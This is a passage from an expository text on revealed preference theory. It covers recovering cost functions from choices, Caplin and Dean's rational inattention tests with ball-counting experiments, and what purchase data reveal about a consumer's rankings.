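If there are finitely many choices, each from a closed and bounded set, and the chosen order is continuous, the condition guarantees a continuous utility function that increases in that order. Unlike Afriat's proof, this one gives no formula for the function. It combines the order and the revealed preferences into a partial ranking, then uses a general theorem to show that some continuous utility function agrees with that ranking. The result also doesn't guarantee a concave function, because a mixture of two options may not be defined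 in a general set of options.

### Known rewards and an unknown cost

So far the observer has known the budgets and looked for the utility function. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) reverse the problem by taking the utility function as known and looking for the cost function. They aim to connect Afriat's theorem to the cost of acquiring information, but the same question arises in any setting with known rewards but unknown effort.

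Suppose an employer pays Hugo by the item for proofreading pages and solving puzzles. He cares only about his pay, and he can stop after finishing a fraction of an item and receive that fraction of the fee. The bundle (1, 3) now means one page and three puzzles.

| | Pay per page | Pay per puzzle | Work done | Earned | What the other day's work would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2 | 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 5 |
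| Day 2 | 1 | 2 | (1, 3) | 7 | 2 |

Each observation k now consists of a known utility function u_k and a chosen bundle b_k. For Hugo, u_1 is 2 × pages + puzzles, and u_2 is pages + 2 × puzzles. The observer looks for a single cost function g that applies to all observations, and a threshold γ_k for each one, such that b_k has the highest u_k of all bundles whose cost under g is at most γ_k.

The threshold may differ between days, since Hugo may have more energy on some than on others, but the cost function must be the same every day. If it could change too, the observer could explain any record by supposing that on each day Hugo was able to do exactly the work that paid no more than what he did. With a single cost function, raising the threshold can only add options, so on a high-energy day Hugo could do anything he could do on a low-energy one.

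### Deriving the inequalities

Suppose that b_t was chosen in observation t, and compare it with b_s, the choice from another observation.

1. *If b_s would have given more utility, it cost more than γ_t.* Otherwise the chooser could have taken it instead of b_t.
2. *If b_s would have given the same utility, it cost at least γ_t.* Suppose it cost less. If g is continuous, all bundles close enough to b_s also cost less than γ_t. If u_t is locally non-satiated, one of them is better than b_s and therefore better than b_t, so the chooser did not take the best available bundle.

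The chooser took b_s in observation s, so b_s cost at most γ_s. The first comparison therefore implies that γ_s > γ_t, and the second implies that γ_s ≥ γ_t. Around a cycle of such comparisons the thresholds never fall, so they must all be equal.

This is GARP for a new matrix with the entries

a_ts = u_t(b_t) − u_t(b_s),

the utility the chooser would have lost by taking b_s instead of b_t. For Hugo the rows are (0, −1) and (5, 0), so GARP holds. Day 1 implies that (1, 3) costs more than (2, 0), and day 2 does not contradict this.

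The method of Fostel and colleagues now provides numbers v_t and positive weights λ_t with

v_s ≤ v_t + λ_t (u_t(b_t) − u_t(b_s)).

A bundle that beats the chosen one must have a higher cost, but these inequalities give it a lower v. We therefore reverse the scale by setting g_t = M − v_t, where M is any number large enough to make every g_t positive. Substituting this and multiplying by −1 gives

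g_s ≥ g_t + λ_t (u_t(b_s) − u_t(b_t)) for all s and t.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy state the same inequalities in their theorem, but a sign error in their appendix produces a version with the utility difference reversed.

Here the weight λ_t is the cost of an extra unit of utility, whereas in Afriat's problem it is the utility of an extra unit of money. If b_s would have given one more unit of utility than b_t in observation t, then b_s must cost at least λ_t more than b_t.

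### Building the cost function

The costs and weights give a cost for every bundle:

g(b) = the maximum over all observations k of g_k + λ_k (u_k(b) − u_k(b_k)).

The thresholds are the costs of the chosen bundles, γ_k = g_k. The proof that this works is again short.

1. *Every chosen bundle keeps its cost.* At b_s, the term for observation s is g_s, and the inequalities prevent any other term from exceeding it.
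2. *No bundle within the threshold is better.* If g(b) is at most g_k, then the term for observation k is also at most g_k. Since λ_k is positive, u_k(b) can't exceed u_k(b_k).

For Hugo, costs of 1 and 2 and weights of 1 solve the inequalities. The first requires g_2 to be at least 1 + (5 − 4) = 2, and the second requires g_1 to be at least 2 + (2 − 7) = −3. The cost function is

g(pages, puzzles) = max{2 × pages + puzzles − 3, pages + 2 × puzzles − 5}.

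| Work | Term 1 | Term 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), done on day 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| (1, 3), done on day 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | −3 | −5 | −3 |

On day 1 Hugo could do anything costing at most 1. The edge of this budget set runs straight from (2, 0) to (⅔, 2⅔), then straight to (0, 3). Every point on the first segment would have earned him exactly 4 on day 1, so that segment is an indifference curve of u_1. The day 2 edge runs straight from (2½, 0) to (1, 3), then straight to (0, 3½). Every point on its second segment would have earned him exactly 7 on day 2, so that segment is an indifference curve of u_2.

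This happens in general. Where the term for observation k is the largest, the cost equals the threshold g_k exactly when u_k(b) equals u_k(b_k). Hugo's budget edges consist of pieces of his indifference curves, much as Cara's indifference curves consisted of pieces of her budget lines.

The edge therefore largely reproduces what the observer already knew. According to the recovered cost function, Hugo could have done (1, 2) on day 1 and earned the same 4, but his choices are no evidence that he could. Any continuous cost function that fits must put everything worth more than 4 out of his reach that day, and it may also put (1, 2) out of reach. The rest of the edge depends on the weights. If the day 2 weight is ½ instead of 1, the inequalities still hold, but (0, 3) costs 1.5 and is out of reach on day 1. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy therefore say that the data can't identify the original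 constraints.

### What the cost numbers mean

Doing nothing costs Hugo −3, but the negative sign has no significance. Adding 3 to every cost and both thresholds gives doing nothing a cost of zero and leaves his options unchanged. Any other relabelling that keeps the costs and thresholds in the same order also leaves his options unchanged. Like utility, cost here is only a ranking, and the only firm conclusion about Hugo's two days is that (1, 3) costs him more than (2, 0).

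The numbers say more if every weight is 1. The inequalities then rearrange to

u_t(b_t) − g_t ≥ u_t(b_s) − g_s.

A threshold is now unnecessary because the chooser takes the bundle with the largest utility minus cost. This is the counterpart of quasilinear utility, and it requires the new matrix to satisfy cyclical monotonicity. Hugo's matrix does, since its only cycle sums to −1 + 5 = 4. His inequalities require g_2 − g_1 to lie between 1 and 5, so the extra effort of (1, 3) over (2, 0) is worth between 1 and 5 to him in pay. This measurement assumes that he can always work a little more if the pay justifies it. A threshold seems to be a better description of someone with a fixed working day.

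In another special case, the threshold is the same in every observation. Hugo's choices fail the test under this restriction, because he could have done (1, 3) on day 1 and earned 5. With equal thresholds, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's formula assigns the same cost to every chosen bundle, and a higher cost to any bundle that would have earned more than a chosen one in the observation where that one was chosen. Their remark that the recovered cost would be constant therefore holds only across the chosen bundles.

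The shape of the cost function depends on the known utilities. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so Hugo's linear pay gives a convex cost function, meaning that a mixture of two bundles never costs more than the same mixture of their costs. Concave utilities, which are more common in economics, may not give a convex cost function, but the tangent method can still produce one in some cases. The observer replaces each smooth, concave utility function with its tangent at the chosen bundle. If the inequalities still have a solution, the maximum of the new terms is a convex cost function that fits the choices.

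### Which assumptions each problem needs

Both problems require a locally non-satiated utility function and a cost that varies continuously with the bundle, but the assumptions support different comparisons in each.

| | Finding the utility | Finding the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak comparison | An affordable bundle is no better than the chosen one. This follows from optimality alone. | An equally good bundle costs at least the threshold. This needs non-satiation and continuity. |
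| Strict comparison | A cheaper bundle is strictly worse. This needs non-satiation and continuity. | A better bundle costs more than the threshold. This follows from optimality alone. |

The observer's assumptions also change. When the budgets are known, the observer can check whether the price function is continuous but has to assume that the unknown utility is non-satiated. When the utility is known, the observer can check non-satiation but has to assume that the unknown price function is continuous.

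Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's published proof uses the assumptions differently. For the strict comparison, they use non-satiation of the cost to find a bundle near b_s that is cheaper than b_s and still better than b_t. They don't need this bundle, because b_s was itself better and within reach. They then assume the weak comparison, which is the step that needs an argument. The error does not affect the theorem, which assumes that the utilities are locally non-satiated and the cost is continuous, but it obscures the fact that non-satiation of the cost is unnecessary. If any continuous cost function fits the choices, the formula gives one that also rises with the quantities and is locally non-satiated, as long as the known utilities have these properties.

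### Costs that jump

Continuity can't be dropped in the same way. Iris does the same kind of work as Hugo. On day 1 each page and each puzzle pays 1, and she does two pages. On day 2 a page pays 2 and a puzzle pays 1, and she does two puzzles. She earns 2 each day.

A cost function with jumps explains this.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| No pages and at most two puzzles | 1 |
| Some pages, at most two, and no puzzles | 2 |
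| Anything else | 3 |

Let her thresholds be 2 on day 1 and 1 on day 2. On day 1 she can do up to two pages or up to two puzzles, but not both, so the most she can earn is 2. On day 2 she can do only the puzzles, and the most she can earn is again 2. More work never costs less, so the cost function is monotone.

No continuous cost function fits. Two pages would have earned her 4 on day 2, so they must have been out of reach, and the threshold must have been lower on day 2 than on day 1. Two puzzles were within reach on day 2, so they cost less than her day 1 threshold. With a continuous cost, she could have done two puzzles and a small part of a third on day 1 and earned more than 2. The matrix leads to the same conclusion, because its rows are (0, 0) and (−2, 0), so it contains a cycle with one tie and one strict comparison.

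Two observations are therefore enough to rule out a continuous cost function, whereas no finite list of ordinary purchases can rule out a continuous utility function. Jumps in cost are plausible. Starting a second kind of task may require a trip or new software, however little of it Iris does, and an office that closes at five puts a hard limit on the rest of her work.

If the observer allows the cost function to jump, only the strict comparison remains, and it rules out only cycles in which every comparison is strict. De Pascale and Pegon use the same condition for utility. It is also sufficient if the known utilities never fall when quantities rise. To build the cost function, the observer lists the chosen bundles so that b_s comes after b_t whenever b_s would have been strictly better than b_t in observation t. The cost of any bundle is then the list position of the first chosen bundle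 that contains at least as much of every good. If no chosen bundle does, the cost is higher than every position in the list.

Some choices fail even this test. Suppose Jack does two puzzles on a day when pages pay 2 and puzzles pay 1, and two pages on a day when the rates are swapped. He earns 2 each day, but the other day's work would have earned him 4. Two pages must have exceeded the first day's threshold, and two puzzles the second day's, so each threshold would have to be lower than the other. No cost function of any shape can explain his choices if he cares only about pay.

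A small change to Iris's contract shows why the utility must be non-satiated. Suppose her employer pays at most 2 in total on day 1. The cost function 2 × pages + puzzles, with thresholds of 4 and 2, now explains both days and has no jumps. Two puzzles would have cost her less than her threshold on day 1, but she had no reason to use the spare effort because more work would have earned nothing. An observer who knows the contract will know about the cap, but will find it harder to tell whether Iris's effort jumps, since that is part of the cost the observer is trying to recover.

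## Reconstructing the cost of information from mistaken choices

Hugo knew what each page and each puzzle would pay. People often have to find out which option is better before they choose, which takes time and attention. Someone who stops looking early will sometimes choose the worse option.

Suppose Kate sees a screen with 100 red and blue balls and has to say whether 49 or 51 of them are red. The two numbers are equally likely, and a correct answer pays 2. Guessing earns her 1 on average, while counting the balls would earn her 2 for certain. If the effort of counting outweighs the extra 1, she does best to guess, although she will be wrong half the time. Economists call this behavior *rational inattention*.

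An observer who could assume any cost of counting might be able to explain any mistake. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) gives the exact condition under which a finite set of choices can be explained by an *information cost*, the cost of learning about the state of the world before acting. Here the state is the number of red balls. The observer knows the payoffs and the probability of each state, but not what the chooser learned or how much it cost to learn it.

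### Inferring what the chooser knew

The test requires data on how often the chooser takes each action in each state. Knowing only that Kate says "49" half the time isn't enough, because she could be right every time or wrong every time. The experimenter therefore gives her the same problem repeatedly and records her answers separately for each state.

Caplin and Dean illustrate the test with two problems, which we can restate in terms of the balls:

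| | Pay for a correct "49" | Pay for a correct "51" | Kate's share correct in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 10 | 20 | 2/3 |
| Problem 2 | 10 | 10 | 3/4 |

The *revealed posterior* of an action is the probability of each state given that the chooser took that action. If μ(ω) is the probability of state ω and P(a|ω) is the share of times the chooser takes action a in that state, Bayes' rule gives

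γ_a(ω) = μ(ω)P(a|ω) / (the sum of μ(ν)P(a|ν) over all states ν).

When Kate says "49" in problem 1, the probability that she is right is 2/3. She may have felt surer on some occasions than others, in which case this revealed posterior is the average of her beliefs when she gave that answer.

The first condition, *no improving action switches* (NIAS), requires that no other available action has a higher average payoff at the revealed posterior of each chosen action. In problem 1, saying "49" earns Kate 10 × 2/3 = 6⅔ on average, and saying "51" on those occasions would have earned 20 × 1/3 = 6⅔, so she passes with a tie. Had she been right only 60% of the time when she said "49", it would have earned 6 and "51" would have earned 8. No information cost could explain that choice, because she could have changed her answer without learning more.

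### Exchanging information between problems

The second condition concerns how much Kate learned. An *information source* is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. The observer can't see her source, but can construct a revealed source by treating each of her actions as a signal. Let G(A, π) be the average payoff in problem A from using source π and taking the best action after each signal.

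| | With the 2/3 source | With the 3/4 source |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 10 | 11¼ |
| Problem 2 | 6⅔ | 7½ |

Kate used the 2/3 source in problem 1 and the 3/4 source in problem 2, for a total expected payoff of 17½. Swapping the sources would have raised this to 11¼ + 6⅔ = 17 11/12. She would still have used each source once, so her total information cost would have been the same, whatever each source cost. Therefore, no information cost can explain her choices.

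Considering the problems separately leads to the same contradiction. In problem 1, the better source was worth 1¼ more and she did not use it, so it must have cost at least 1¼ more. In problem 2, it was worth only 5/6 more and she did use it, so it must have cost at most 5/6 more.

Caplin and Dean call the general condition *no improving attention cycles* (NIAC). It applies cyclical monotonicity to information by requiring that no exchange of revealed sources around a cycle of problems raises the total payoff.

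Kate may have known more than her answers reveal, because she may have given the same answer after different signals. The revealed source merges those signals, which amounts to adding noise, so it ranks no higher than her true source in the *Blackwell order*. (One source ranks at least as high as another if adding noise to the first can produce the second.) Merging the signals doesn't lower her payoff in the problem where she used the source, because she gave the same answer after each of them. In any other problem, the true source gives her at least as high a payoff as the revealed one. So if exchanging the revealed sources between problems would raise her total payoff, exchanging the true ones would raise it by at least as much.

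### Building the cost function

NIAS and NIAC are also sufficient. Suppose that Leo faces the same two problems but is right 3/4 of the time in problem 1 and 2/3 of the time in problem 2. His total is 17 11/12, and an exchange would lower it to 17½. The observer needs costs K that satisfy

G(A, π_A) − K(π_A) ≥ G(A, π_B) − K(π_B) for all problems A and B,

where π_A is the revealed source in problem A. Caplin and Dean find them by treating the choices as an assignment problem, in which each problem gets one source and the aim is to make the total payoff as large as possible. NIAC implies that the observed assignment is the best one. A theorem by Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann then provides a price for each source, such that no problem would yield more, net of price, with a different source. These prices serve as the information costs, and every source the chooser never used gets an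 infinite cost.

Leo's choices imply only that the 3/4 source costs between 5/6 and 1¼ more than the 2/3 source. If learning nothing is free and no cost is negative, the observer can also bound each cost. Leo could have earned 10 in problem 1 by always saying "51", so the 3/4 source, which earned him 11¼, cost at most 1¼. The 3/4 source therefore costs between 5/6 and 1¼, and the 2/3 source costs at most 5/12.

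Caplin and Dean prove that if the observer sees only the final choices, exactly the same two conditions apply to someone who learns in steps, such as a person who counts the balls row by row and stops when sure enough. Passing the test is therefore not evidence for one way of gathering information over another.

### Assumptions about the cost that finite data cannot refute

An infinite cost for every unused source is hard to believe. Economists usually make three more natural assumptions:

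- A source never costs less than another that ranks below it in the Blackwell order.
- The chooser can mix two sources, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which to use, and the mixture costs no more than the average of their costs.
- Learning nothing is free, and no cost is negative.

Any choices that satisfy NIAS and NIAC also fit a cost function with all three properties. The proof starts with the costs above and extends them in three steps.

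1. *Add noisier versions.* If adding noise to a used source can produce some other source, that source gets the cost of the cheapest used source from which it can be produced. It costs the same as that source and pays no more, so the chooser has no reason to switch. The used sources keep their original prices, because a chooser would never have used a noisier source when a better one was cheaper.
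2. *Add mixtures.* Each mixture gets the lowest average cost of any sources that produce it. Its payoff is the average of their payoffs, so it can't be a better choice than all of them.
3. *Subtract the cost of learning nothing from every cost.* Learning nothing is the noisiest source of all, so it already had the lowest cost. Subtracting the same amount everywhere changes no comparison.

These assumptions are like concavity and monotonicity in Afriat's theorem, which no finite list of purchases can refute. But choices can refute the stronger assumption that more information always costs strictly more. In problem 1 Kate earned 10, but she could have earned the same by always saying "51". Her information did not increase her earnings, so she would not have used it if it had cost more than learning nothing.

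### Equal weights and the Blackwell order

Information costs fit the framework used for Hugo's work. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy match the parts as follows:

| Hugo's problem | The information problem |
|---|---|
| Bundle of work | Information source |
| Pay for the bundle | Average payoff G from the source |
| More of each kind of work | Higher in the Blackwell order |
| Cost of the work | Information cost |

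With this translation, NIAC holds exactly when the Afriat-type inequalities for Hugo's costs have a solution with every weight equal to 1. The formula for Hugo's cost function, with G in place of his pay, then gives a finite cost for every source, including those the chooser never used. If Leo's two sources cost ¼ and 1¼, the formula with weights of 1 gives:

| Share correct in each state | Payoff in problem 1 | Payoff in problem 2 | Cost |
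|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 10 | 6⅔ | ¼ |
| 3/4 | 11¼ | 7½ | 1¼ |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

These are the lowest costs at which no other source would have been better for Leo, given the costs of the two he used. Certainty must cost him at least 5, but his choices are equally consistent with a cost of 500.

If the weights may differ, Kate's choices also fit. Her matrix, with rows (0, −1¼) and (5/6, 0), satisfies GARP, and the inequalities have a solution if the weight in problem 2 is at least 1.5 times the weight in problem 1. This would make sense if she was tired or bored during problem 1 and so made less effort for each unit of pay. NIAC excludes this explanation because it requires effort and pay to trade off at the same rate in every problem.

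Subtracting the cost from the payoff also removes two assumptions from the proof. The proof with a budget threshold needed a continuous cost and a locally non-satiated payoff to compare two equally good options, but here every inequality follows from optimality alone.

The difference matters because the payoff from information is often flat. Suppose Mia gets 10 on Monday whichever number she says, and she says the correct one every time. On Tuesday only a correct answer pays 10, and she always says "49". She may have had plenty of time on Monday and none on Tuesday, so thresholds with a continuous cost explain her behaviour. Her choices still violate GARP, because the threshold version of the test assumes local non-satiation, which Monday's payoff doesn't satisfy. If the cost is instead subtracted from the payoff, no cost function fits, because her Monday choices imply that certainty costs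 no more than learning nothing, and her Tuesday choices imply that it costs at least 5 more.

Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck (2020), in *Costly information acquisition*, extend the theory to costs that are not subtracted from the payoff. They provide tests for costs that multiply the payoff, for limits on the information available, and for more general combinations of payoff and cost. This covers an unknown delay, the cost of which rises with the size of the payment the chooser is waiting for.

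Kate's choices only just fit a multiplicative cost. Suppose that waiting for the 3/4 source reduces the value of any payment to 8/9 of what it would otherwise be, while the 2/3 source involves no delay. Both sources are then worth 10 in problem 1 and 6⅔ in problem 2, so she could choose either. Her failure of NIAC therefore shows only that no subtracted cost explains her choices.

### Experiments with coloured balls

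Caplin and Dean tested the theory on New York University students, using screens of 100 balls like Kate's. The students had no time limit, so they could count the balls if they wanted to be certain. Each student faced four problems 50 times, and one of the 200 answers, drawn at random, determined their pay on top of a 10-dollar fee.

In the first experiment, 46 students had to tell whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for a reward of 2, 10, 20 or 30 dollars. When the reward is the same for both answers, NIAC requires only that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. Average accuracy rose from 62% at 2 dollars to 77% at 30 dollars.

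The second experiment tested whether a new option could make an old one more popular. A safe option paid 23 dollars, while a second option paid 21 dollars if there were 49 red balls and 25 if there were 51. With so little at stake, many students might not look closely. The experimenters then added an option that paid 40 dollars for 49 red balls and nothing for 51, which made it worth finding out the number. When there were 51 red balls, the share of students choosing the second option rose from 23% to 39%.

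This result is evidence against two rival explanations of mistakes: that people's tastes vary at random, and that people receive a noisy signal whose quality they can't change. If attention is fixed, both explanations imply that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

In the third experiment, 24 students saw screens with 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. The reward for telling 29 from 31 could differ from the reward for telling 69 from 71. When one distinction was worth 10 dollars and the other 1 dollar, students were right 72.8% of the time on the 10-dollar distinction and 64.9% of the time on the 1-dollar one.

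| Experiment | What changed | Students with no significant NIAS violation | Students with no significant NIAC violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the reward | 98% | 83% |
| 2 | An added option | 91% | 65% |
| 3 | Which states mattered | 92% | 79% |

These pass rates may be too high, because 50 repetitions may be too few to detect a small violation. The first experiment is also an easy test, since most theories of effort predict that people try at least as hard for more money. I find the second experiment more convincing, because there the theory predicts something that simpler rival theories rule out.

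The recovered costs can still be imprecise. If we treat the students in the first experiment as one person who values each dollar equally, the 15-point rise in accuracy cost at least 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 dollars, because that person did not acquire the extra accuracy when the reward was 2 dollars, and at most 30 × 0.15 = 4.50 dollars, because the person did acquire it when the reward was 30 dollars. The problems that offered 10 and 20 dollars can narrow this range by limiting the cost of each part of the rise. Caplin and Dean show that problems with sufficiently similar payoffs can make the bounds as tight as the observer likes, if the chooser switches between sources from one problem to the next.

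### The shape of the cost function

Applied work usually assumes a formula for the cost. The most popular is the Shannon cost, which is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It has a single unknown number, κ, the cost of each unit by which entropy falls. When two states are equally likely and a correct answer pays r in either, the Shannon cost implies that the share correct, q, satisfies

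ln(q/(1 − q)) = r/κ.

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2017) tested NIAS and NIAC on 52 students. The experiment paid in points that raised the chance of winning $40, because expected utility is proportional to the probability of a prize but need not be proportional to money. 81% of the students had no significant violation of either condition, so for each of them, some information cost could explain their choices.

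The Shannon cost did much worse. Average accuracy was 67% for a reward of 5 points and 75% for 95 points. If we fit κ to the accuracy at 5 points, the formula predicts an accuracy above 99.99% at 95 points. Averaging over people with different costs could distort this comparison, but the individual results show the same pattern. In 221 comparisons between reward levels for the same person, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts in 66 and significantly faster in 8.

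The Shannon cost also ignores that some states are harder to tell apart than others. It implies *invariance under compression*, meaning that merging states with identical payoffs does not change behaviour. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) prove that this is the key property distinguishing the Shannon cost. In Dean and Neligh's experiments, the property failed in the task with balls, where 50 looks more like 51 than like 60. It was a reasonable approximation when students had to find the most frequent letter in a grid and say whether it came early or late in the alphabet.

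A broader class, the *posterior-separable* costs, keeps part of the Shannon structure. The cost is the average of T(posterior) over all signals, minus T(prior), where T is any strictly convex function of beliefs. If costs take this form, a small change in the prior probabilities should leave the posteriors unchanged. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, with 54 students, this prediction held fairly well when the probability of one state rose from 0.5 to 0.6, but not when it rose to 0.75 or 0.85.

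de Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, show which preferences correspond to such costs. Their data are choices between menus, made before the person learns anything. If the person already behaves as a rationally inattentive chooser, two further axioms are equivalent to a posterior-separable cost with a mild smoothness condition:

- If the person gains nothing from adding either of two sets of options to a menu, they gain nothing from adding both.
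- For every menu there is a single option that the person values as highly as the menu, and adding it to the menu gains them nothing. Taking that option would be as good as learning and then choosing.

The first axiom can fail if T has a kink at the prior, so that even a little learning has a substantial cost. Investigating may then not be worth the cost when a bet on only one of the two states is available, but may be worth it when both bets are.

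Once the utility function is fixed, preferences over menus determine the information cost uniquely, whereas Caplin and Dean's data only place bounds on it. The value of a menu is net of the cost of learning, so comparing menus reveals that cost. But uniqueness requires the person's preferences over every possible menu, which no experiment could collect.

### When the utility is unknown too

So far the observer has known what each outcome is worth to the chooser. If the utility is also unknown, a constant utility function with zero information cost explains any set of choices, because every action is then optimal and information has no value. Local non-satiation excluded the same trivial explanation for shoppers, and the observer needs an assumption to exclude it here too.

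Caplin and Dean require that at least one chosen action be strictly better than some available alternative. This is enough to make the theory testable when the same prizes appear in several problems. In a version of their example, a closed red cup and a closed blue cup are on a table. One contains tea and the other coffee, and Nina can find out which is which. When a glass of tea is also on the table, she always takes the closed cup with the tea. Without the glass, she takes the red cup, whatever it contains.

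If she is not indifferent, the first set of choices implies that she prefers tea. She could have had tea from the glass without learning anything, so finding the right cup must have cost her nothing. But then she should also have found it when there was no glass. So no utility function that distinguishes tea from coffee can explain her choices, for any information cost and any initial beliefs that give both arrangements some chance.

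The observer needs at least two problems, because NIAC holds automatically with only one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* applies the test to automated sensors such as radars and allows a different utility function in each problem. It requires every NIAS and NIAC inequality to hold with a margin of at least ε to exclude the constant solution.

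The margin makes the test reject some people whose choices are consistent. Someone who counts every ball in both of two problems uses the same source twice, and the margin would require each use to cost less than the other, which is impossible. The size of ε makes no difference unless the observer also limits the size of the utilities, because doubling all the utilities and costs doubles every margin.

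The margin also restores little content if each problem can have its own utility function. An observer who did not know Kate's pay could suppose that a correct answer was worth 10 to her in problem 1 and 20 in problem 2. Her greater accuracy in problem 2 would then look like a sensible response to a larger reward.

This works for any choices in which different actions have different revealed posteriors. The observer can pick any smooth, strictly convex function T of beliefs and define the cost of a source as the average of T over its posteriors. The observer then sets each action's payoffs so that its expected payoff, as a function of beliefs, is the tangent to T at the action's revealed posterior. A tangent to T never rises above it, so no source can give a positive payoff after costs. The chooser's own sources give zero, so they are optimal. Each chosen action is also strictly better than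 the others at its revealed posterior, so the explanation does not depend on indifference. To learn anything about the information cost, the observer must therefore know the payoffs or have some reason to hold utility fixed across problems, as with Nina's tea and coffee.

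## What the data determine about preferences and what they leave open

Leo's choices fixed the cost of his information only to within a range. A shopper's purchases leave even more open, because they fit many utility functions, and these can disagree about which of two purchased bundles is better. Here are two solutions to Cara's Afriat inequalities:

| | Level of (3, 3) | Level of (4, 1) | Level of (1, 3) | Weights |
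|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0 | −3 | −6 | 1, 1, 1.5 |
| Solution B | 0 | −7 | −6 | 1, 7/3, 1.5 |

Each solution gives a utility function that explains all three receipts. Cara prefers (4, 1) to (1, 3) in solution A and the reverse in solution B.

### Levels, gaps and weights

The levels can vary much more than this. If (3, 3) has a level of 0, the other two bundles can have any negative levels, because the observer can satisfy every inequality by making the first weight small enough and the other two large enough. The level of (4, 1) could be −1 and that of (1, 3) minus a million, or the other way round. The gaps between the levels are therefore no evidence of how much more Cara likes one bundle than another.

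The weights look more informative. In every solution, observation 2's weight is at least as large as observation 1's, and observation 3's is at least 1.5 times as large. An extra pound seems to have been worth more to Cara when she spent 5 or 6 than when she spent 18.

But this follows from the observer's choice of a concave function, and no finite list of purchases can test whether utility is concave. Replacing U with e^U leaves the ranking of all bundles unchanged and multiplies the marginal utility of money in each observation by e raised to that observation's utility level. The weights in solution A then become 1, 0.05 and 0.004, so an extra pound now adds the least utility in the observation where Cara spent the least.

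Fostel and colleagues warn against "imputing too much meaning" to the constructed function. They note that if every off-diagonal entry of the revealed preference matrix is positive, the observer can produce any ranking of the purchased bundles, because their inductive method can then take the observations in any order and give each new bundle a lower utility level than the one before. With ten such purchases, there are 10!, or more than 3.6 million, possible strict rankings.

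This happens when each bundle was too expensive on every other occasion. Cara's second and third receipts are an example.

### The comparisons that every function shares

Cara's receipts do show that (3, 3) is better than both other bundles. In general, one purchased bundle is at least as good as another under every locally non-satiated utility function that rationalises the data if and only if a chain of revealed preferences leads from the first to the second. It is strictly better under every such function if and only if at least one such chain contains a strict revealed preference. *Revealed Price Preference* derives this result from Quah's work on rankings of the observed bundles.

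A chain forces the comparison for the same reasons that GARP is necessary. For the converse, suppose that no chain leads from x to y. The observer can then add a strict preference for y over x to the revealed preferences, because this would create a forbidden cycle only if a chain already led from x to y. Some utility function therefore ranks y above x without contradicting any purchase. If chains lead from x to y but none contains a strict preference, the same reasoning shows that the two bundles can tie.

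Varian extended such comparisons in 1982 to bundles the shopper never bought. He considered every set of prices at which the shopper could buy a given bundle without violating GARP, and examined what the purchase would reveal at each.

Cara bought neither (2, 1½) nor (0, 2), but her choices still rank them. In observation 2 she chose (4, 1) when (2, 1½) was cheaper, so she would buy (2, 1½) only if (4, 1) cost more. Since (4, 1) has two more apples and half a loaf less, two apples would then have to cost more than half a loaf. (2, 1½) differs from (0, 2) in the same way, so it would also cost more than (0, 2). Cara would therefore buy (2, 1½) only when she could have had (0, 2) for less, so she must prefer (2, 1½).

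Chambers and Echenique (2022), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, give an exact condition for such comparisons. A bundle x is better than y in every concave, increasing utility function that rationalises the data if and only if x is a mixture of bundles that meet three requirements:

- each is revealed preferred to x or to y, possibly through a chain (for this purpose, every bundle counts as revealed preferred to itself);
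- at least one is revealed preferred to y;
- at least one of these revealed preferences is strict.

The bundle (2, 1½) is halfway between (4, 1) and (0, 2), so under a concave utility function its utility is at least the average of theirs. Since (4, 1) is strictly better for Cara than (2, 1½), (0, 2) must be worse for her than (2, 1½).

Unlike in Afriat's theorem, assuming concavity here can lead an observer to wrong conclusions about how the consumer ranks bundles she never bought. An increasing utility function that isn't concave could fit the same three receipts and rank (0, 2) above (2, 1½).

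Varian's method can also fail if the choices violate GARP. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) shows this for choices that pass every pairwise comparison but contain a longer cycle, as in the earlier three-good example. The purchases there were (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4). Each cost 22 when (2, 2, 2) would have cost 20, so all three are strictly revealed preferred to (2, 2, 2). Because (2, 2, 2) is the average of the three, at least one of them costs no more than (2, 2, 2) at any prices. Buying (2, 2, 2) would therefore always contradict one of the earlier choices.

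Since no prices are left to check, Varian's method can't even rule out that (2, 2, 2) is the worst bundle, although it contains more of every good than (1, 1, 1). Aguiar and colleagues get informative bounds by applying the method to two observations at a time and combining the results.

### Compensation and predictions

Varian also used revealed preferences to bound how much money would compensate a shopper for a change in prices. Suppose Cara buys (4, 1) for 6 at prices (1, 2), and the prices then change to (2, 1). How much money would she now need to be as well off as before?

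- *At most 9.* That is what (4, 1) costs at the new prices.
- *At least 3.* Any bundle that cost less than 6 at the old prices is worse than (4, 1). The cheapest way to buy a bundle that cost at least 6 then is to buy three loaves, which now cost 3.

The observer can't even tell whether Cara needs more money than before or less. The upper limit would fall to 5 if her choices showed that (1, 3) is at least as good as (4, 1), but they leave this open.

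The observer can also predict what a shopper will buy from a new budget. The prediction is the set of all bundles that cost the full amount and keep the list of observed choices consistent with GARP when added to it. Suppose Cara has 11 to spend when an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 3. Both (4, 1) and (1, 3) cost exactly 11.

If she bought more than four apples and spent the rest on bread, her bundle would have cost less than 6 in observation 2, when she chose (4, 1). She would then be choosing a bundle strictly worse than (4, 1) when she could afford (4, 1). If she bought less than one apple, her bundle would have cost less than 5 in observation 3, and the same argument applies to (1, 3). Nothing excludes the bundles in between, so the prediction is that she will buy between one and four apples, when she could afford up to five and a half.

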